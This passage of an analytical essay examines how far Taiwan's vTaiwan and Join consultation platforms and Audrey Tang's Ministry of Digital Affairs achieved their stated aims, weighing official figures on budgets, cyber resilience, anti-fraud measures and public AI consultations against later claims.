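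The government sent parliament a draft alcohol bill in late April. After the change of government in May, the new cabinet withdrew all pending bills and never reintroduced this one. Nobody had rejected the recommendations themselves, but the new government adopted the Uber points that same month, so it could have revived this bill too.

By August 2018 vTaiwan claimed on its website that it had handled 26 cases and that 80% of them (about 21) had led to "decisive government action". It did not define such action in the claim, so a bill that died in parliament might count. Some cases did affect the law. For example, vTaiwan says on its website that the process helped to pass an act that lets financial firms test new services on a small scale. Later accounts exaggerate the record. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (Yang and Bachmann, 2025) says that vTaiwan contributed to 26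 pieces of legislation, as if every case had produced a law.

Many of the case studies were written by people with a stake in the outcome. Tang co-wrote the best-known one, *vTaiwan* (2018), with Hsiao, Lin and two others, and Small and colleagues, who wrote another, made Polis. These writers know best what the organisers did and how people voted, but they cannot show that the government would have decided differently without vTaiwan, because they have no comparable issue that went through the ministries in the usual way. Rising agreement in Polis also doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind, since participants may have written statements that were easier to accept.

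Critics from inside the movement were more concerned about vTaiwan's lack of power. Jason Hsu, a former activist and opposition legislator who had helped create vTaiwan, told MIT Technology Review that it was "a tiger without teeth" because the government could ignore it. CL Kao said that if the government kept ignoring vTaiwan, the process might come to look like "openwashing", a pretence of transparency. He wanted the government to use vTaiwan for pension and labour reform, which mattered to far more people than digital regulation did. Karen Yu, a legislator for the ruling party, said that vTaiwan was not a high priority and had at times come "close to death".

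The volunteers had reason to expect more. Barry writes that when Jaclyn Tsai asked them for the platform in December 2014, she offered binding consultation, with government decisions tied to the public will expressed there. On SayIt, Tang describes a weaker arrangement in which cabinet members decide, "informed by" the earlier stages. In 2018 Tang pointed to a bill that would oblige the government to support open discussion of digital-economy issues, but it was unclear how much weight officials would have to give the results.

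Beth Noveck, who directs the Governance Lab at New York University, called vTaiwan "a step in the right direction" in 2018, but concluded in a later post, *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?*, that its early success had not lasted. She quotes Hsu's statement to the Daily Beast that the platform had not been used for any major decision since 2018, so the two critics' accounts are not independent. vTaiwan was still discussing electric vehicles in July 2019, according to the reposted BBC report. But vTaiwan's own count supports the critics, since it rose only from 26 to "more than 28" by December 2023.

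vTaiwan has since turned to AI. In 2023 it worked with the British think tank Chatham House and the AI Objectives Institute on an OpenAI project about public input into AI. In December 2024, as Yang and Bachmann describe, it held a round table on AI regulation with the Taiwan Network Information Center, to gather views for a planned basic law. Gelauff's 2026 survey also lists polis.tw, a Taiwanese copy of the software in use since 2023, with code from PDIS, Tang's former team. The volunteers are still active, but these projects do not answer Hsu's complaint about binding force.

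### Whether the method moved inside government

Tang told MIT Technology Review that Join was a vTaiwan within the government, with "senior career public servants instead of g0v volunteers". On this view, it matters less if vTaiwan fades, because ministries now do the same work. By August 2018, Join had nearly five million users, while 200,000 people had taken part in a vTaiwan discussion. Both platforms started in 2015, so Join was not an offshoot of vTaiwan.

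Join also requires agencies to give a reasoned answer to any petition that gathers 5,000 signatures, although they may still refuse the request. vTaiwan has no such threshold, but outside accounts often confuse the two platforms. For example, the Computational Democracy Project's case page on vTaiwan wrongly describes the platform as run by PDIS. By June 2022, people had made 13,853 proposals on Join, and 289 of them, about 2%, had reached the threshold, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung. One successful petition came from a group of businesswomen who wanted to lift restrictions on menstrual cups. They collected 6,100 signatures in two weeks, and the authorities approved the proposal in March 2017.

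Most answered petitions need not involve any meeting. The part that resembles vTaiwan is the collaborative meeting, which the participation officers, civil servants assigned to this work in each ministry, run with PDIS. PDIS's *Collaborative Meeting Process* sets out six steps:

1. At a monthly meeting the officers vote on which topics to take up. Most come from Join petitions with more than 5,000 signatures or from the ministries, and those that cross departments or divide opinion have the best chance.
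2. A coordinating ministry contacts the petitioner, confirms what the petition asks for and invites the people affected.
3. PDIS and the ministries collect past policy discussions, research and opposing views.
4. They hold a preparatory meeting to define the core problem.
5. Petitioners, affected groups and officials meet, agree on the facts and work out possible solutions.
6. The digital minister reports to the premier and the other ministers. If the cabinet makes no ruling, each ministry considers whether to use the ideas.

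The Hengchun petition for helicopter ambulances shows why the fourth step matters, because the discussion moved from helicopters to the local hospital. A similar shift followed a petition to punish drunk driving, sexual assault and child abuse by caning. More than 10,000 people voted on the issue in Polis, and MIT Technology Review reports that they agreed on prevention measures, such as alcohol locks in cars, and not on anything to do with caning. Officials may find this convenient, since it lets them avoid a demand that thousands of people signed.

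The sixth step still did not make proposals binding. Tang could take a proposal to the premier, which no volunteer could do, but the ministries remained free to drop it.

The study *What Predicts Government Responsiveness* offers evidence that does not depend on Tang. It covers 156 Join petitions that passed the threshold and received a formal answer between September 2015 and December 2018. Answers were better when a petition concerned several agencies, gave more sources for its arguments or attracted more public attention. Over the period replies became slower, but agencies did more to involve the public. The greater public involvement fits what Tang was trying to do, and the better answers to petitions concerning several agencies fit the participation officers' preference for topics that cross departments. However, the study does not compare ministries with and without participation officers,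 so the officers may not have caused the improvement.

Chen's thesis comparing the two platforms, *Taiwan's E-Participation in Public Policy*, is less favourable to Tang's reply. It used documents and interviews and found that Join was better established in the ministries but had less influence on policy, because it lacked a way to bring participants' views into decisions. It also found that both platforms had a narrow group of users and no adequate legal basis. Wu Min Hsuan, an activist who had occupied parliament in 2014, however, thought Join was much more productive than vTaiwan. The ministries adopted part of the method, but they used it on selected topics and kept the final decision.

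PDIS tried to make the work more regular with its *Open Government Participation Officer Network Reformation* (2020, amended April 2021), which required each ministry to propose at least one topic a year and send staff to lead a discussion table twice a year. PDIS was to review each meeting with the officers and could ask a ministry to free staff for an important case. Bertelsmann Stiftung still described the officers as active in September 2022. It is unclear whether the network still runs. Under its rules, it relied on PDIS for preparation, training and review, so it would have been hard to keep going without that team or a replacement.

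The best-known g0v tool of Tang's time in office involved no consultation. When Taiwan began rationing face masks through pharmacies in February 2020, volunteers built online maps showing which pharmacies had masks left, using stock figures that the government published as open data. The government had been less cooperative in 2012, when the interior ministry made its property data harder to copy after volunteers mapped it. Publishing the mask figures did not require the government to give up any control over policy.

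## What official records show about the Ministry of Digital Affairs, 2022 to 2024

Tang had promoted these methods without a budget or regulatory power. Tang gained both on 27 August 2022, when the government opened the Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) with Tang as its first minister. Parliament could now ask what the ministry's spending had achieved. The ministry wrote most of the official records itself, but readers can compare their dates and counts with Tang's later statements.

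### A minister with a ministry

The legislature approved the ministry in December 2021, and by March 2022 Tang was in charge of the preparations. The ministry took over work on telecommunications, cybersecurity, government data and digital industries from the transport and economic ministries, the communications regulator and the cabinet's cybersecurity department. In a 2025 conversation published on archive.tw, Tang told the doctoral researcher Richard Haddock that they had brought together the units they had worked with most during the pandemic. Tang also said they had at first paid for their own official travel as minister without portfolio.

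The ministry's annual performance reports for 2024 (*113年度施政績效報告*) and 2025 (*114年度施政績效報告*) give the budgets in billions of New Taiwan dollars and the number of staff each December.

| Year | Regular budget | Special budget | Total | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5.56 | 8.06 | 13.62 | 547 |
| 2024 | 7.10 | 7.81 | 14.91 | 514 |
| 2025 | 5.82 | 4.69 | 10.51 | 509 |

The special budgets paid for infrastructure and made up more than half of the total while Tang was minister. The law allowed 598 staff, but the ministry had trouble recruiting and did not fill all the posts in these years.

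The new job did not fit easily with Tang's condition of neither giving nor taking orders. Tang told Haddock that a minister without portfolio could not have directed 32 ministries, each with its own culture. That was a good reason to rely on persuasion in the earlier job, but it did not apply to the head of a single ministry. MODA also regulated companies, which had to follow its orders however Tang ran the office. According to its April 2024 report, by March it had inspected 24 firms over the security of personal data and refused to register nine payment companies.

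It is harder to tell how far the condition still held among the staff, because the evidence comes mainly from Tang. At the ministry's first meeting, Tang asked staff about their plans, which fits the condition, but everyone present knew that the public could read the exchange.

Tang was more interested in what a ministry could make permanent. They told Haddock that a minister without portfolio's projects often fade when a new minister takes over, but a successor must complete infrastructure that parliament has already funded. Tang therefore wanted to fund public participation and resilience as infrastructure.

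### Cyberattacks and cut cables

In August 2022, a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, set off Chinese military exercises and cyberattacks. In MODA's *Interview with The Der Spiegel*, from 2023, Tang said that denial-of-service attacks, which flood a site with requests so that real visitors cannot reach it, reached 23 times their previous peak on the worst day. MODA had not yet formally opened, but it put its website online at the same hour as the military drill, and Tang said the site never went down.

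For protection, the site used an Anycast network, which spreads traffic across servers in many places, and the InterPlanetary File System, a peer-to-peer network in which anyone who has downloaded a page can pass it on to others. An attacker would have to disable every computer in the peer-to-peer network, and Tang put their number at more than 200,000.

Tang acknowledged that the peer-to-peer method suits only pages that look the same to every visitor. It works for announcements but not for filing a tax return, so it could not protect many of the services people would miss most. Since both protections were running, the site's survival doesn't show which one mattered.

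An undersea cable to the Matsu islands, close to the Chinese coast, had recently been out of action when Tang spoke to Der Spiegel. During the repair, a state-backed telecoms centre tested receivers there for low- and medium-orbit satellites, in addition to the microwave link already in use. Medium-orbit systems need fewer satellites, but the signal takes longer to arrive. Tang wanted several suppliers because the war in Ukraine had shown the danger of relying on one.

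Tang promised more than 700 satellite sites by the end of 2024. MODA reported that 773 were finished, about seven months after Tang left. The sites use medium-orbit satellites from SES and low-orbit ones from OneWeb. They are meant to keep the government's chain of command connected in an emergency and would not put ordinary households back online. Tang was also working with Google, Amazon and Microsoft to keep the computing needed for domestic video meetings inside Taiwan, so that officials could still hold them if every international cable failed.

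MODA's *第11屆第1會期業務報告* (March 2024), Tang's last report to the legislature, also describes small drills. In one, mobile phones switched to a rival company's network. In another, fire departments in Taichung and Tainan used an emergency network for remote medical care and drone surveys after a simulated earthquake. The equipment worked at that scale, but the drills could not show how it would perform in a blockade or a major disaster.

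### The legislature's complaint about fraud

Voters paid more attention to fraud than to satellites. Legislators complained in a resolution that MODA had "no sense of presence" in the fight against fraud and talked only about technical support. Police had recorded 13,363 fraud cases from January to May, 21% more than a year earlier. The resolution gives the year only as "this year", which must mean 2023. Legislators also cited an online poll in which 81% of respondents were dissatisfied with MODA, the worst result for any ministry.

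They had also counted how often the government's anti-fraud plan mentioned each agency. The interior ministry appeared 127 times, the justice ministry 99, the financial regulator 25, the communications regulator 16 and MODA 10. Even the foreign ministry, which reposted fraud warnings on the websites of its offices abroad, appeared more often than MODA. The legislature ordered MODA to publish a quarterly report on its anti-fraud work.

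The figures were weak evidence of failure. The poll was online and may have attracted people who were already angry, and a count of names in a plan is a poor measure of work. The rise in cases included fraud of every kind, much of it a police responsibility. MODA replied in its quarterly report that the plan gave it the lead in only three areas: data security at online shops, fraud through third-party payment companies, and scams that collect money from victims through game points.

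The Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) could show some progress against fraud involving online shopping, payment companies and game points. Scammers often phone shoppers with details of a real order, so MODA urged online shops to print codes on parcels instead of customers' phone numbers. Taipei Times (2023) reported that Momo, friDay and Books.com.tw had adopted such codes and that three other companies were testing them. By March 2024, MODA had approved 40 payment companies under its registration scheme, and monthly cases involving game points had fallen from a peak of 1,600 in 2023 to a little over a hundred.

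On 7 March, Tang defended the ministry by pointing out that online shops under its supervision had not appeared on the police list of high-risk sellers for five months, but accepted that the public now expected more (TVBS News, *Audrey Tang highlights Ministry of Digital Affairs success*, 2024).

MODA also reported that the Taiwan Network Information Center, which manages Taiwan's internet addresses, had blocked 42,593 domains from 2023 to March 2024. Police, prosecutors or courts identify a harmful site, and internet providers then stop directing users to it. The total for 2021 and 2022 together was 2,975, according to Tang's report to the legislature. Use of the system grew partly because the center had begun to accept urgent requests in more kinds of cases. The counts don't measure how many people the blocks protected, since a scammer can register another domain.

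MODA described its remit correctly, but part of the complaint was that the remit was too narrow. Fake celebrity advertisements on social media, which angered many people, fell outside all three areas of the remit. Tang later told Haddock that the ministry was unusual in combining public services, cybersecurity and the oversight of platforms such as Facebook and YouTube. That description fits MODA better after the fraud law of July 2024 than before it.

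### The 94% fall in impersonation ads

The Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act was partly the work of Tang, who offered a draft in May 2024, the month they left office. Under the draft, large platforms would need a legal representative in Taiwan and face fines of up to NT$25 million. Shan's *Ministry to build fraud-reporting system* reported that Tang's successor, Huang Yen-nun, was still asking legislators to pass the bill at the new minister's first legislative hearing. Parliament passed the law on 16 July and the president promulgated it on 31 July, according to MODA. The law covers several industries, but AmCham Taiwan's *Taiwan Grapples with Intensifying Cybercrime* (2025) judged large online platforms to be its main target.

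Tang can claim more credit for the amended Electronic Signatures Act, which took effect three days before Tang left office. Shan reported that under the act, platforms could show only advertisements whose buyers had signed electronically. MODA's summary of the seven main changes does not include this rule, so the duty to check advertisers probably came from the fraud law.

Tang has since said on archive.tw that impersonation scam ads fell by more than 94% within 12 months of the fraud law taking effect. On SayIt, they said that "deepfake impersonation scams" had fallen by that much in 2025 and that the problem was "close to solved".

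MODA has scanned online advertising platforms for likely scams since 29 December 2023, when Tang was still minister. In the worst week of 2024, the scans found 38,139 ads impersonating someone. In December 2025, they found an average of about 2,278 a week, 94% fewer. The count includes impersonation ads that don't use deepfakes, and it includes ads whether or not anyone lost money to them.

Measuring from the worst week also makes the fall look bigger. MODA gives the year of that peak but not the week, so the peak may have come before the law. If an average week in 2024 had half as many ads as the worst one, the fall would be 88%, which is still large. Scammers may also have moved to places the scans do not cover or made their ads harder to recognise.

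MODA's count of investment ads fell even further, by 98%, but other organisations' counts fell by less. TVBS News' *Taiwan sees 48% drop in investment fraud cases* (2025) gives daily figures from the government's anti-fraud command centre, but these work out to a 52% drop rather than the 48% in the title. Taipei Times reported the annual count by Gogolook, which makes a popular caller-identification app.

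| What was counted | Earlier | Later | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation ads found by MODA | 38,139 in the worst week of 2024 | about 2,278 a week in December 2025 | 94% |
| Investment ads found by MODA | 77,484 in the worst week of 2024 | about 1,749 a week in December 2025 | 98% |
| Investment fraud cases | 186 a day in December 2024 | 90 a day in March 2025 | 52% |
| Other fraud cases | 314 a day in December 2024 | 250 a day in March 2025 | 20% |
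| Scam calls and texts | about 40 million in 2024 | about 25 million in 2025 | 37% |

Police figures on losses are inconclusive. At Huang's hearing, the opposition legislator Lin Kuo-cheng cited figures showing that losses rose from NT$4.29 billion in 2019 to NT$8.944 billion in 2023, and cases from about 23,000 to 38,000. That is a poor record for the government as a whole, but MODA existed for only the last 16 months of the period, and the figures predate the law. Later case counts are not comparable with these. Even the lower rate of March 2025 equals about 124,000 cases a year, so the authorities must have been counting differently.

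Meanwhile, reports of fraud from the public increased. MODA's Fraudbuster website opened on 30 September 2024, and by the end of 2025, 260,444 reports to it had been confirmed as fraud, or about 17,000 a month. MODA's *United Against Fraud* (2026) gives a total of 542,082 by 13 July 2026, or about 44,000 a month that year. Over the same months, the number of impersonation ads in MODA's scans fell further, to about 670 a week. The website also covers other kinds of fraud and had become better known, and eight people had each submitted more than 10,000 reports. Still, it is hard to call the wider problem close to solved while the public keeps finding so much fraud.

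The ads probably became much rarer, and the law probably helped by making platforms responsible for checking who pays for them. In late May 2024, after Tang had left, MODA also opened a mailbox where public figures could report ads that used their names, and the Fraudbuster site followed that autumn. Tang contributed the early scans and a draft of the law, but the decline Tang cites happened under their successors.

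### Consulting the public about AI

In March 2023, Tang started the Alignment Assemblies, which gather public views on how AI should behave, with Saffron Huang and Divya Siddarth of the Collective Intelligence Project. In MODA's *Conversation with Yasmin Green and Örkesh Dölet*, from October 2023, Green, who runs Google's Jigsaw unit, asked whether this was ministry work. Tang called it "my 20% project", meaning a sideline to the main job.

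About 1,000 Americans, chosen to be representative of the country, used Polis to propose and vote on principles for the AI company Anthropic. The organisers turned the statements that had support across groups into a "constitution", written rules for training an AI model. Tang said that the resulting model was as capable as the usual one and less biased. In the experiment with OpenAI, participants repeatedly chose between two statements and could add their own. The Anthropic exercise shows that a company can train a model on rules the public helped to write, but because the participants were American, it provides little evidence of what people in Taiwan wanted.

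MODA ran its own online consultation, the Ideathon. Participants needed a Taiwanese phone number or, if they were abroad, a secure login. A language model grouped their contributions, and Tang could then question a group and receive an answer composed from its members' arguments. Tang found this more useful than a summary. Green asked whether the model sometimes gave bizarre answers, and Tang replied that it was now well tuned. A more serious worry is that the model may express a plausible view that nobody in the group holds, and the members are not there to correct it.

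Tang also recalled that during vTaiwan's consultation on Airbnb, the company had emailed its members in Taiwan to ask them to support it on Polis. Tang thought such campaigns gained little, because a statement had to convince both sides. Random selection offers better protection against them, because a company cannot decide who takes part.

In 2024 the ministry held a citizen deliberation on online information and fraud. Tang said on archive.tw, about that year's two laws, that "we translated those ideas into law". If Tang meant the citizens' ideas, their influence on the laws is hard to establish. Tang's report to the legislature in March 2024 already proposed that online investment ads carry a verified digital signature, so the ministry may have brought that idea to the citizens instead of getting it from them.

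### The ministry under Huang and Lin

Huang set three priorities in May 2024: fighting fraud, making networks more resilient and developing the digital economy. His deputy, Lin Yi-jing, succeeded him on 1 September 2025. Lin's report to the legislature in April 2026 lists the AI industry, cybersecurity, fraud and digital government. Fighting fraud, once a minor part of the ministry's work, had become central to it. The Executive Yuan's *新世代打擊詐欺策略行動綱領 2.0* (2025), the next version of the anti-fraud plan, names MODA as one of five coordinating agencies. The ministry was still writing the quarterly reports in January 2025.

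Huang and Lin also had powers that Tang had lacked. In 2025 the ministry fined Meta, Facebook's owner, NT$1 million in May and NT$15 million in June for breaking the fraud law, Taipei Times reported. Legislators had pressed Huang to be this firm from the start. At Huang's first hearing, Lin Chun-hsien of the ruling party complained that platforms removed investment ads on police orders and then let the same ads return. Huang had been in office for barely a week, so the complaint concerned a problem he had inherited, but he was responsible for the ministry's work by the spring of 2025. TVBS News' *Taiwan sees 32% spike in online fraud cases in one week* (2025) reported 3,401 confirmed cases in the week to 3 May, though one week's figures are not enough to show a trend.

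The emphasis on democracy became less visible. Tang had told Green that MODA had a department for the "democracy network" where other ministries had one for international cooperation. The attendance list in MODA's *第15次主管會議紀錄* (2025) shows that by August 2025 the ministry had a department of digital international affairs. Under Lin, the ministry consulted experts and industry on its planned rules on AI risk. It also asked specialists in children's rights, human rights and gender to help assess the effects of the AI Basic Act, which parliament passed in December 2025. The report describes no citizen deliberation like the one in 2024.

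Some of Tang's civic programmes survived. The Civic Tech Pilot Field, which pairs volunteer programmers and companies with local governments, reached its third edition in 2026 (MODA, *2026 Civic Action Hub*, 2026). That year the organisers chose four of 29 teams to work on disaster resilience (MODA, 2026). Tang also told Haddock that the participation officers had "stayed strong", but acknowledged that during the pandemic they had explained policy more than they had deliberated over it.

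The official text-message service also continued, sending government messages from 111, a number scammers cannot easily imitate. In early 2024 the ministry expected to send a total of 100 million messages by the end of that year. It reported passing that number by the end of 2025, so growth was probably slower than planned.

Tang's hope that infrastructure budgets would outlast a minister was only partly fulfilled. Huang completed the satellite network, as Tang had expected. But the ministry's total budget fell by about 30% in 2025, and cuts stopped two of its 44 monitored programmes until parliament approved more money that August. In 2026 the ministry arranged maintenance for 196 satellite sites, about a quarter of the 773 it had reported building.
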